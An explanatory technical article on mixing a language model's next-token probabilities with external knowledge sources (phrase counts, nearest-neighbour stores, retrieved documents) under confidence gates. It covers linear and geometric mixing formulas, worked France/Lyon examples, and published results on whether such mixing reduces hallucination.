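# Confidence-gated mixing of a language model with an external knowledge source during decoding, and whether it reduces hallucination

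## What is mixed during decoding, and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a selection rule picks one to add to the text. Repeating this process is called decoding. The facts in the output, such as Napoleon's birthplace, come from numbers fixed during training. If the information encoded in those numbers is outdated or wrong, the model can produce fluent but false text, which is one meaning of "hallucination".

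Confidence-gated mixing is one family of remedies. It combines the model's next-token probabilities with a second set derived from outside evidence, such as a collection of documents, before the selection rule picks a token. A rule called the gate sets how much the outside evidence counts at that token, usually from an estimate of how reliable the model and the evidence each are.

### From scores to a token

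The last layer of the network produces one raw score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p(w) = exp(z(w) / T) / Σ exp(z(v) / T)

Here z(w) is the logit of token w, the sum runs over every token v, and T is the temperature, normally 1. The probabilities depend only on T and the differences between logits. At T = 1, a token whose logit is 2.77 higher than another's is about sixteen times as likely. Lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution and raising it flattens it, but the ranking of tokens stays the same. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it sometimes picks an unlikely one.

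In an invented example, the text so far is "The capital of France is", and the outside evidence is a passage that wrongly names Lyon as the capital.

| Next token | Model distribution | Source distribution | Even mix of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Lyon | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.375 |
| other | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.125 |

The model distribution is what the language model produces without the passage, and the source distribution is what the evidence suggests. The last column comes from the simplest way to combine them, linear mixing:

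p(w) = λ × source(w) + (1 − λ) × model(w)

The source weight λ runs from 0 (ignore the evidence) to 1 (ignore the model). *MLP Memory* (2025) gives this as the formula of kNN-LM, a 2020 system that builds its source distribution from similar contexts in stored text. With λ = 0.5, Paris gets half of 0.20 plus half of 0.80, or 0.50, and Lyon gets half of 0.70 plus half of 0.05, or 0.375. Greedy decoding still writes "Paris". Sampling writes "Lyon" three times in eight, against one in twenty for the model alone, so the damage from a bad source depends on the selection rule as well as on λ. (Multiplying the probabilities instead of averaging them, or pushing past the source altogether, gives different numbers.)

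### Measures of confidence and disagreement

A gate needs something to measure. The most common choice is entropy, which captures how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

Entropy is zero when one token holds all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. Most papers on this topic treat low entropy as high confidence. With natural logarithms, and with "other" counted as a single outcome, the model's entropy in the example is 0.61 and the source's is 0.80. A cruder measure is the margin, the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens. If "other" consists of many tokens with tiny probabilities, the margin is 0.75 for the model and 0.50 for the source. The two measures can give conflicting results because entropy depends on the whole tail of the distribution, which the margin ignores. For example, a distribution with half its probability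 on one token and the rest spread over thousands has a large margin but also high entropy.

Two other quantities compare the distributions with each other. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log( p(w) / q(w) )

which is the average extra surprise from predicting with q when the tokens really come from p. It is lopsided. In the example it is 1.04 with the model as p and 1.53 with the source as p. It also becomes infinite when q gives zero to a token that p allows, a practical nuisance, since a source built from phrase counts gives zero to most of the vocabulary. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each side with their midpoint m, the plain average of the two:

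JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. The midpoint here is the even mix in the table, and the divergence is 0.27.

None of these numbers measures whether an answer is true. Swapping the labels on the two columns, so that the model favours Lyon and the evidence favours Paris, leaves the Jensen–Shannon divergence unchanged. A model can also have low entropy when its answer is wrong.

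Abu-Shaira and Shi (2026), in *Online Domain-aware LLM Decoding for Continual Domain Evolution*, combine most of these parts in one system. Their source is a prefix tree, a store of short phrases that grows as new customer conversations arrive. After "activate your plan", an older entry in the tree might continue with "4G" and a newer one with "5G". The tree scores each continuation by its frequency, its recency and the length of the matching phrase. The model's confidence is one minus the ratio of its entropy to the maximum possible entropy, and the tree's confidence is the probability of its top token. After some adjustments, including one based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence over each side's top five tokens, the source weight is the tree's share of the total confidence. The system then mixes the two distributions linearly and picks the most probable token.

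The method raised ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, by 0.065 over the best baseline on a telecoms chatbot dataset. The dataset has about 26,000 samples, and the authors made its product details change over time. The result is decent evidence that mixing can keep a model's wording current, but weak evidence about hallucination, because ROUGE-L doesn't count false statements.

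### Factual errors and unfaithful statements

Many definitions of hallucination combine different faults. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), for instance, defines hallucination to include false content, self-contradictory content and content without reliable grounding. This is a problem for mixing methods because changing λ can reduce one of these faults while increasing another.

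*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes factuality hallucinations from faithfulness hallucinations. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or cannot be checked against them, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions, the supplied text or the answer's own logic. For example, a summary might place the source of the Nile in the mountain ranges of central Africa when the retrieved passage places it in the Great Lakes region. Only the departure from supplied text matters for mixing. Here, a factual error is a statement that is false about the world, and an unfaithful statement is one that the supplied evidence does not support, whether or not it is true.

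In the France example, "Lyon" is faithful to the passage but false, and the true answer, "Paris", is unfaithful. Raising λ to 1 makes greedy decoding copy the passage, which replaces the unfaithful statement with a factual error. A benchmark that scores only agreement with the passage would count this as an improvement.

The misplaced capital is an exaggerated example, but documents that were once correct can cause the same problem. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review by a different Huang, gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office and a question about who holds it today. Copying the name is faithful to the passage but answers the question incorrectly. The same name would be correct if the question asked who held the office according to the document. A formula that uses only the two probability distributions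 cannot distinguish these tasks unless the gate also receives information about the task.

Huang also points to a problem with methods that compare predictions with and without the passage. If the passage contains a wrong date, that date may be the token whose probability falls most when the passage is removed. Boosting such tokens then increases both faithfulness to the passage and factual error.

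In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often models copy a false answer from a document when they would otherwise answer correctly. They first asked each question without documents and kept the questions the model answered correctly. Then they edited one assertion in a supporting passage to favour a chosen wrong answer of the same type, and counted how often the model gave that answer. One set of instructions told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they looked mistaken. The other allowed prior knowledge to override them. The table gives the results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Each range covers three positions of the answer within the passage.

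| System | Documents take priority | Prior knowledge may override |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20–21% | 8–9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13–19% | 3–8% |
| Open models of 7–9 billion parameters (average of four) | 34–43% | 23–28% |
| Search agents trained by reinforcement learning (average of four) | 44–52% | 36–40% |

Older and smaller models did worse in other set-ups. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1 each abandoned correct answers in about 56% of cases when all the retrieved context was wrong. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models gave 2,350 answers when shown a misleading passage. Of these, 59.6% repeated the planted answer, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and 4.3% were correct. The three studies differ too much in models and materials to show a trend. All three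 placed the documents in the model's input, so they describe the problem a gate is meant to solve, not how well any gate works.

Instructions help, but not enough. Across the three question sets in *RAG-Stress*, permission to use prior knowledge lowered the average copying rate by 11 to 14 percentage points. However, *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports that models still did badly on conflicting evidence when the prompt told them to put the correct answer first and treat the context with scepticism. The paper attributes part of the difficulty to controlling how strongly each source influences decoding. Unlike an instruction, λ controls that influence directly.

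### Where outside knowledge can enter

The usual method is to add retrieved text to the prompt, often called retrieval-augmented generation. A search system finds passages, software pastes them into the model's input, and decoding runs as normal. A second method, used by RETRO (2022), feeds encoded passages into extra attention blocks partway through the network. A third, used by kNN-LM, changes only the output probabilities. *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (2024) divides the field along these lines, and *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth method, writing the documents into the model's weights.

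Confidence-gated mixing belongs to the output route. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) calls this route the least intrusive, while Tang and colleagues rank it as more invasive than using the prompt. Both descriptions are fair, because output mixing leaves the network unchanged but needs access to the logits, which a service that returns only finished text does not provide. A system can also combine routes, for example by running the same model a second time with the passage in its prompt to get the source distribution.

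*On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023) suggests that retrieval at the top of the network might favour surface matches in wording over matches in meaning. But the same study found that RETRO, which uses retrieved text in its inner layers, also gained mostly from surface overlap.

Deciding how much weight to give a source is separate from deciding whether to retrieve, though both decisions often use the same signal. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes FLARE as drafting the next sentence and running a search if any token's probability falls below a threshold. DRAGIN adds attention signals to the trigger, SeaKR bases its trigger on the model's internal states, and Self-RAG trains the model to emit special tokens that request retrieval. These methods use confidence to gate the search, but once the retrieved passage is in the prompt, no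 explicit number controls how much it influences each token.

The difference between triggering a search and mixing distributions matters most when the model is confidently wrong. A trigger that depends on low confidence will not fire, so the system retrieves no evidence to compare with the model's answer. A mixing rule has access to both the model's distribution and the knowledge source's, so it can at least detect that they disagree.

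### From fixed weights to gates

Mixing next-token distributions is much older than neural language models. An n-gram model predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences. Longer sequences are more informative but rarer, so in 1980 Frederick Jelinek and Robert Mercer averaged the predictions from sequences of different lengths. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes the scheme as a weighted sum of n-gram models of every length, with weights that add up to one and are the same at every position in the text.

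A small change makes the weights increase with the amount of evidence, which is already a simple form of gating. *Nacrith* (2026), a text-compression system, gives the longer sequence a weight of n / (n + 5), where n is the number of times its context has already appeared. The weight is 0.17 after one earlier appearance, 0.5 after five, and 0.9 after forty-five.

Neural systems also moved from a fixed mixing weight to a computed one. kNN-LM used the same λ for every token, and its successor SPALM learned a gating function in 2021. In 2024, the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* separated methods with a preset mixing parameter from those that compute it from the retrieved results and the model's output. Infini-gram also revived the use of corpus counts by looking up phrases of any length in trillions of tokens.

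A fixed mixing weight λ suits language badly because only some tokens depend on specific facts. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, illustrate this with a sentence saying that Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769 in Ajaccio, Corsica, to Letizia Bonaparte. The date, place and names are specific facts, while the rest is ordinary English plus the general knowledge that people have mothers and birthplaces. They criticise nearest-neighbour models for "constant, indiscriminate look-ups". A constant λ has the same defect, because a value high enough to correct a wrong year also lets the source interfere with "was" and "in", which the model can predict without help.

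Measurements from inside models also suggest that using the same mixing weight for every token is wasteful. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that function words typically became the leading candidate around layer 5, and recalled facts around layer 15. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) computed the entropy of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B produced on competition mathematics problems. About half had entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. Those proportions come from mathematical reasoning and may not carry over to encyclopaedic prose.

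High entropy does not identify factual tokens, though. The highest-entropy tokens in that study were mostly connectives and openings such as "however", "because" and "suppose", where several continuations are reasonable and a document has little to contribute. A gate that raises λ whenever entropy is high would often raise it on these tokens. It could also act too late. For three-token answers, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that the first token emerged around layer 27 in Pythia-6.9B, and the next two around layers 20 and 12. The model therefore does most of the work of recalling "New York City" when it predicts the first token, and a gate that reacts only at the second is too late to change which city the sentence names.

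## Getting next-token probabilities from an external source

To mix a document collection with a language model during decoding, a system has to turn the collection's text into a probability distribution over the model's vocabulary at every token. It can count which tokens followed the same phrase in a large corpus, look up stored contexts that resemble the current one, or run the language model a second time with retrieved documents in its prompt. These methods can give very different distributions for the same question, so a confidence score that works for one may be of little use for another.

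### Counting phrases in a corpus

The classical n-gram model stores a table of phrase counts, and the table grows almost exponentially with phrase length. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) estimate that a table of five-token phrases would take 28 terabytes for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. Their system instead stores the corpus itself and a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there.

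For the string "aabaca", the sorted list of suffixes is a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca, ca. The four suffixes that start with "a" are next to each other, and the same holds for any longer phrase. To count a phrase, the software uses binary search to find the first and last suffixes that start with it, then computes the count from their positions. The tokens that immediately follow the phrase in those suffixes give the next-token counts.

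The index takes up seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its pointer. For RedPajama, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index is 10 terabytes, and one machine with 128 processors built it in about two days. It stays on disk and needs no GPU. Counting a phrase's occurrences takes under 20 milliseconds, but computing a full next-token distribution takes about 180, so a 300-token answer would need almost a minute of lookups.

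At each token, infini-gram looks for the longest suffix of the text so far that occurs anywhere in the corpus. If s is that suffix, then

source(w) = count(s followed by w) / count(s)

Classical back-off instead shortens the phrase until it finds one followed by the token being scored, so different tokens can end up with different phrases and the probabilities need a correction to sum to one. Infini-gram chooses the suffix before considering any next token, so its probabilities need no such correction.

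It also means that a single occurrence is enough to stop the search. Suppose the text so far is "Our guide insisted that the capital of France is", each word is one token, and an invented corpus has these counts:

| Phrase | Occurrences | Then "Paris" | Then "Lyon" | Then anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "insisted that the capital of France is" | 0 | – | – | – |
| "that the capital of France is" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
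| "the capital of France is" | 200 | 160 | 4 | 36 |

Infini-gram uses the second row. It gives "Lyon" a probability of 1 and every other token 0, although "Paris" follows the shorter phrase forty times as often as "Lyon" does. The one match could come from a novel, or from a sentence that later corrects the mistake. Mixing this distribution linearly with the model's from the earlier France example (0.80 for Paris, 0.05 for Lyon) makes greedy decoding choose "Lyon" at any λ above 0.43.

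Blending in the shorter phrase would soften this. Under the weighting in *Nacrith*, "Lyon" gets 0.18 and "Paris" 0.67.

This matters less on ordinary text than the example suggests. Liu and colleagues tested infini-gram on 50 documents from each domain of the Pile, a mixed collection of web pages, books, code and papers, after removing documents from the index that overlapped heavily with the test text. Infini-gram gave the actual next token a probability above 0.5 in 47% of cases, which is what the paper means by "47% accuracy". A five-gram model managed 29%. For matches of at least 15 tokens, infini-gram's accuracy was above 75%, and the number of times the match occurred made little difference. For more than half of all tokens, the corpus contained only one continuation, as in the "Lyon" example above, and infini-gram was right in 75% of those cases.

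Most tokens don't state facts, though. The paper's examples of successful predictions are the later pieces of a long word such as "hippopotamus", stock phrases such as "born in", and the rest of a name that has already begun ("Trinity College" after "Tr"). Infini-gram was "not very good at recalling factual knowledge", for example at predicting the first token of a name, so it is weakest at the token where factual errors usually begin.

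Liu and colleagues also mixed infini-gram linearly with neural models, using one λ when the corpus contains a single continuation and another when it contains several. They measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A perfect score is 1, and the last column gives the share of the distance to 1 that mixing removed.

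| Model | Test text | Alone | Mixed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SILO, 1.3 billion parameters | Enron emails | 15.71 | 4.85 | 73% |
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion | The Pile | 14.61 | 9.93 | 34% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | The Pile | 8.61 | 7.36 | 16% |
| Llama-2, 70 billion (larger index) | The Pile | 4.65 | 3.95 | 19% |

The 73% is therefore a best case, from a small model trained only on public-domain text and predicting office email, where signatures and forwarded messages probably make exact matches unusually useful. On Wikipedia articles newer than the indexed corpora, a single round of mixing improved Llama-2 13B by 0–6%, depending on the month, compared with 23% on the Pile. Setting λ with a random forest, a small learned predictor that used the lengths and counts of the matches, raised the range to 3–20%, an early hint that the mixing weight matters as much as the source.

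The paper reports that in preliminary experiments, using the mixture for open-ended generation "might not be helpful, and even harmful", because infini-gram sometimes predicted completely irrelevant tokens and the text drifted off topic. Perplexity can't reveal this problem because the test always supplies the true preceding text, whereas in generation a bad token becomes part of the next lookup.

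The later *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the index from 3.5 times the size of the corpus to 44% of it, and works on raw bytes, so it needs no tokenizer. But counting a string of ten bytes or fewer can take 0.4 seconds, and counting a string of 1,000 bytes takes 8 to 25 seconds on the larger corpora. That is fast enough to find test questions in training data, as the paper does, but much too slow to repeat for every token of an answer.

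Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026), in *The COUNT*, returned to using a table, which covers phrases of up to six tokens and fills 797 gigabytes of ordinary computer memory. It keeps only phrases that occur at least 265 times, with the 32 most frequent continuations of each. The threshold rules out the single-match problem, but it also discards any fact that the corpus states in a given wording only a few dozen times. In models with up to a billion parameters, mixing the counts into the output at a fixed weight of 0.1 helped less than feeding them into the network as extra input during training. Magnusson and colleagues recommend mixing at the output when retraining isn't an option.

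### Looking up similar contexts

Exact matching treats "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" as unrelated, although nearly the same words can follow both. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built kNN-LM to make use of this similarity. kNN-LM runs the language model once over a text collection and, at every token, stores the model's hidden state paired with the token that came next. The hidden state is a list of 1,024 numbers from the network's last layer that represents the text up to that point. WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, produces 103 million pairs.

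During decoding, the system computes the hidden state of the current text and fetches the 1,024 stored states closest to it. Each neighbour gets a weight that falls exponentially with its distance d. The system adds up the weights of neighbours with the same next token and rescales:

source(w) = Σ exp(−d) over neighbours followed by w / Σ exp(−d) over all neighbours

Suppose there are just three neighbours for "The capital of France is":

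| Stored context | Next token | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital city of France is" | Paris | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| "The seat of the French government is" | Paris | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| "The gastronomic capital of France is" | Lyon | 1.5 | 0.22 |

"Paris" gets 0.69, "Lyon" gets 0.31, and every other token gets zero. All three stored sentences could be reasonable, but the third answers a different question.

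Because the weights are exponential, one close neighbour can receive almost all the weight. In one example from the paper, the text described a New Zealand rugby team that had made a significant "impact on the", and the next word was "development". A stored sentence about the same team received a weight of 0.998. The next neighbour, which had the same three words in a sentence about a different team, received 0.00012. The language model alone gave "development" a probability of 0.124. A phrase count limited to those three words could not have given the relevant sentence more weight.

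On WikiText-103, mixing with this source lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, while mixing with an n-gram model lowered it by only about 0.2. Infini-gram's larger gains came with thousands of times more text. In another test, a model trained on 100 million tokens reached 13.73 using neighbours from a store of 3 billion tokens, while the same kind of model trained on all 3 billion reached 15.17 without neighbours. This suggests that looking up neighbours can replace some training, at least at that scale.

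Khandelwal and colleagues read individual cases and found that kNN-LM helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts. But *kNNProxy* (2026) cites evidence that kNN-LM mainly helps with frequent tokens and does little for rare ones, even when the store contains them.

Building the store takes only one pass through the text and, for WikiText-103, about two hours on one processor to build the search index. But searching it makes decoding slow. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2021) measured kNN-LM as 10 to 30 times slower than the model alone, and at over a second per token when the system read exact vectors from disk. The store also grows with every token of text. At 64 bytes per compressed state, a corpus the size of RedPajama would need about 90 terabytes, nine times as much as infini-gram's index. The stored states work only with the model that produced them, so a new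 model needs a new store.

A cheaper variant retrieves passages first and indexes only their tokens. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution*, use it in their system NEST:

1. Split Wikipedia into about 33 million passages of under 200 tokens and build an ordinary search index over them.
2. When a prompt arrives, retrieve the 40 best passages by a mixture of keyword matching and similarity of meaning.
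3. Run the language model over those passages and store the hidden state and next token at each position.
4. At each token of the answer, search this small store as kNN-LM does.

The store now holds fewer than 8,000 pairs instead of billions, and a new model can reuse the passages because the system recomputes the hidden states. The first search also removes contexts that look similar but are about something else. For example, a sentence about French cooking is less likely to appear among passages retrieved for a question about government.

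The drawback is that the source distribution depends on that first search. If the right passage isn't among the 40 retrieved, the correct answer may have no neighbour, and then no value of λ can add it to the source distribution. In the experiments, the system retrieved only once, using the prompt, so a long answer that moved to a new subject would still draw on passages chosen for the old one.

### Running the model again with documents in its prompt

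The simplest source to set up is the language model itself. The system retrieves a few documents and then runs the model twice at each token, with the same text so far. The run without the documents gives the model distribution, and the run with them in the prompt gives the source distribution.

This approach stores nothing beyond the documents and their search index. It roughly doubles the computation per token. The second run also has to process the documents, but software can reuse most of that computation from one token to the next. Every token gets some probability because softmax never outputs zero. Both runs use the same vocabulary, so their distributions can be mixed without conversion.

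The model can also infer answers that a passage doesn't state, whereas counting and similarity search over the passage can only propose tokens that appear in it. For example, if the passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 and the question asks how old it was in 1950, the model may work out 18, a number that appears nowhere in the text.

Li and colleagues compared putting retrieved passages in the prompt with nearest-neighbour mixing, using the same passage collection for both. Their largest model was Llama-2-Chat 70B, which is now old. It had three passages in its prompt, while the neighbour search could draw on 40.

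| Test | Model alone | Neighbours mixed in | Passages in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 9.9 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| Perplexity on legal text (lower is better) | 6.9 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Factual score for biographies (higher is better) | 34.2 | 36.1 | 52.9 |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

The order reverses in the last row, TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The score is the answer's word overlap with a true reference minus its overlap with a false one. Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to retrieved text about subjects such as astrology and myths, which influences the model more when it is in the prompt. The model evidently uses a passage more fully there, whether the passage helps or misleads. But the table compares complete methods, and the prompt column involves no mixing, so the table doesn't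 show how well the second run would work as one side of a gated mixture.

A deeper problem for mixing is that the second distribution reflects the model's prior knowledge as well as the documents. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with planted false answers, GPT-5.6 usually did not follow the documents even when instructed to prioritise them, which was good because the documents were wrong. But if a model discounts a correct document in the same way, its "source" distribution will still favour the old error, and even setting λ to 1 won't remove it.

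### How the sources compare

| | Corpus counts | Nearest neighbours | Model with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text within reach at one token | Up to trillions of tokens | Billions of tokens, or a few thousand after passage retrieval | The passages in the prompt |
| Tokens with zero probability | All that never followed the matched phrase | All that follow none of the neighbours | None |
| Fit with the model's tokenizer | Needs an index built with the same tokenizer | Needs hidden states from the same model | Automatic |
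| Tracing a token to a document | Exact positions in the corpus | The neighbours and their weights | Only to the prompt as a whole |
| Independence from the model | High, unless the model trained on the same corpus | Partial | Low |

Other sources are variations on these, such as Abu-Shaira and Shi's prefix tree of recent phrases, the copy distribution in CoCoLex and the transition table in GRAD.

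Zero probabilities cause practical problems. Liu and colleagues didn't compute a perplexity for infini-gram alone, because a single zero on a token that actually occurs makes perplexity infinite. A zero may also appear only because the software sampled too few occurrences. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation, the public service estimates a distribution from at most 1,000 occurrences of a phrase, so a continuation that follows a common phrase once in 100,000 times will usually be missing from the sample.

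Tokenizers cause a less obvious kind of failure. Infini-gram matches only whole tokens, so a query for "a" counts the separate word and not the letter. If two models split a name differently, an index built for one doesn't work for the other, so Liu and colleagues had to build three versions of theirs for the models they tested. Nearly all the public indexes use the Llama-2 tokenizer. According to infini-gram's *Indexing Custom Datasets* guide, the vocabulary can have at most 65,535 tokens, which excludes tokenizers like the 100,278-token one Magnusson and colleagues used.

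Tracing works best with counts, since the suffix array gives the exact position of every match. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how a tool called OLMoTrace uses this to find the longest stretches of finished output that appear word for word in the training data. A match shows where the words occur, but not that the document supports the claim or caused the model to write it.

The independence of the two distributions matters because a gate often treats their agreement as evidence that a prediction is correct. When both come from one model, they may agree because they share a mistake. Corpus counts don't pass through the network, but they can repeat errors in the text it learned from. The perplexity results give a rough measure of this overlap, since mixing in counts from the Pile helped GPT-2, which had not trained on the Pile, about twice as much as GPT-Neo, which had.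 Nearest-neighbour search is only partly independent, because the next tokens come from real documents but the model's hidden states determine which documents count as similar. If the model represents two people with similar names in nearly the same way, the search is likely to confuse them too.

### Why a likely continuation may be false

A phrase count measures which words writers tend to put after a given phrase. A neighbour search does the same for contexts that resemble the current one. Neither method checks whether a statement is true, but either can favour a true one if people mostly write true things in that wording.

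Another case from Khandelwal and colleagues shows how indirect the link is. The text says that a singer first performed in an opera in 1909 "as Micaela in Bizet's", and the next word is "Carmen". The language model gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.167, and the neighbours gave it 0.624. The top neighbours were about Mahler's new repertoire, a piano piece and a London theatre, and none mentioned the singer. They raised the probability of "Carmen" because it often follows "Bizet's" in writing about opera. They might well have done the same for a singer who made a debut in *The Pearl Fishers*, another Bizet opera.

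Back-off can drop a word that the fact depends on. If the text is "the gastronomic capital of France is" and the corpus never contains that phrase, infini-gram falls back to "capital of France is" and assigns "Paris" a high probability. The error comes from dropping "gastronomic", and it can occur even if every matching sentence in the corpus is true. The resulting distribution doesn't show that a word was dropped, so a gate could detect this only if it also had the length of the match or the matched phrase itself.

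Large counts aren't reliable either. A thousand sites that copy one false sentence add a thousand to its count, although they amount to one piece of evidence. An article that debunks a myth also adds to the myth's count, because a sentence like "it is a myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon" contains the myth word for word. When a fact changes over time, outdated pages can easily outnumber correct ones.

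Liu and colleagues say in an appendix that infini-gram can greatly outperform Llama-2 70B on LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about facts, though they give no figures. This seems to conflict with their finding that infini-gram is weak on the first token of a name. A possible explanation is that LAMA uses plain, encyclopaedic sentences, which a huge corpus is likely to contain almost word for word. The usual wording then gives the correct fact, but it may not when the question has an unusual form or when the model itself wrote the sentence leading up to the answer.

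Running the model with documents in its prompt has the same problem. Unlike a method based on counts, the model can recognise that an article is debunking a myth, but its probabilities still reflect how likely a continuation is given the passage, and the passage may be wrong.

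## Formulas for combining the two distributions

Once a system has a model distribution and a source distribution, it needs a formula to turn them into one. Linear mixing, the rule used so far, averages the probabilities, with weight λ on the source and 1 − λ on the model. Geometric mixing multiplies them, after raising each to a power:

p(w) = source(w)^τ × model(w)^(1 − τ) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerator over the whole vocabulary, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. When the model and the source both have logits, adding τ times the source's logits to (1 − τ) times the model's and applying softmax gives the same result.

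An exponent τ between 0 and 1 gives a compromise between the two distributions. When τ is above 1, the model's exponent is negative, so the formula divides by the model's probability instead of multiplying by it. This is called extrapolation, and it penalises tokens that only the model rates as likely. The table applies each rule to the France example, in which the passage wrongly names Lyon as the capital.

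| | Paris | Lyon | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model distribution | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Source distribution | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Linear, λ = 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Geometric, τ = 0.5 | 0.564 | 0.264 | 0.173 |
| Extrapolation, τ = 1.5 | 0.036 | 0.935 | 0.029 |

For the geometric row, the square root of 0.80 × 0.20 is 0.400 for Paris. The same step gives 0.187 for Lyon and 0.122 for "other", and dividing each value by their sum, 0.710, gives the probabilities. For extrapolation, the three numerators are 0.10, 2.62 and 0.08. After dividing by their sum, Lyon has a higher probability than the misleading passage gave it.

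Linear mixing is not useful with λ above 1 because it can produce negative probabilities. With λ = 1.5, for example, Paris would get 1.5 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.80 = −0.10. Geometric mixing avoids this because powers of positive numbers stay positive, so *Linear and Geometric Mixtures* (2013) can define it for any real weights, including negative ones.

### Tokens that one side rules out

*Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) explains the difference between averaging and multiplying two distributions in terms of sampling. Averaging is like choosing one distribution at random and drawing a token from it. Multiplying is like drawing a token from each distribution and keeping it only if the two match. A token can therefore be drawn under averaging if either distribution gives it nonzero probability, but under multiplication only if both do.

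| Rule | Source gives the token zero | Model gives the token almost zero |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Keeps 1 − λ of the model's probability | Keeps about λ of the source's probability |
| Geometric | Zero | Usually very low, unless τ is close to 1 |
| Extrapolation | Zero | Can rise far above the source's probability |

Geometric mixing is unusable with raw phrase counts because some of the resulting probabilities are zero. In the earlier invented corpus, infini-gram gave Lyon a probability of 1 and Paris 0. Zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so Paris has a mixed probability of 0 even at τ = 0.01. The model's 0.80 has no effect, and the gate can only switch the source on or off.

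This would happen constantly, because most tokens in Liu and colleagues' test had only one continuation in the corpus. Nearest-neighbour sources have the same problem. Khandelwal and colleagues use linear mixing, as Liu and colleagues do.

The alternative is smoothing, which replaces the zeros with small positive numbers. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) applies Stupid Backoff to infini-gram counts. If a word never follows the full phrase, the software drops the first word of the phrase, searches again, and multiplies the result by 0.4. If no words are left to drop, it uses the word's overall frequency, counting a word that never occurs as occurring once.

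In the invented corpus, "Paris" followed the shorter phrase 160 times out of 200, so it now scores 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, against 1 for "Lyon". Stupid Backoff scores don't add up to one, but geometric mixing rescales its result anyway. An even mix with the model distribution gives Paris 0.61 and Lyon 0.27.

The smoothing constant then matters as much as the gate. Under Stupid Backoff, Lyon becomes more probable than Paris at τ = 0.71. With the same corpus and model, this would happen at τ = 0.17 if the software replaced every zero with one in a million.

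### Averaging compared with multiplying

A linear mix always gives the correct token a probability between those given by the language model and the knowledge source. With a fixed λ, its average accuracy under sampling therefore can't exceed that of the more accurate of the two. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves the same limit for mixtures of whole texts.

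The limit need not hold under greedy decoding. Suppose two questions each have one right and one wrong answer. On the first, the model assigns the right answer a probability of 0.8 and the source assigns it 0.4. On the second, these numbers are reversed. Either one alone answers only one question correctly, but an even mix assigns the right answer 0.6 on each question and so answers both correctly. The limit also need not hold for a gate that raises λ on the questions where the source is better.

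Multiplying the two distributions did better than averaging them in Chan and colleagues' experiments, which covered tasks such as database queries and school mathematics. But those experiments combined two language models, or one model under two prompts, without outside evidence. Multiplication works well when both distributions give the right answer a reasonable probability. When the model alone is wrong and the evidence is right, the model may give the right answer almost no probability, and multiplication then keeps that answer's combined probability low.

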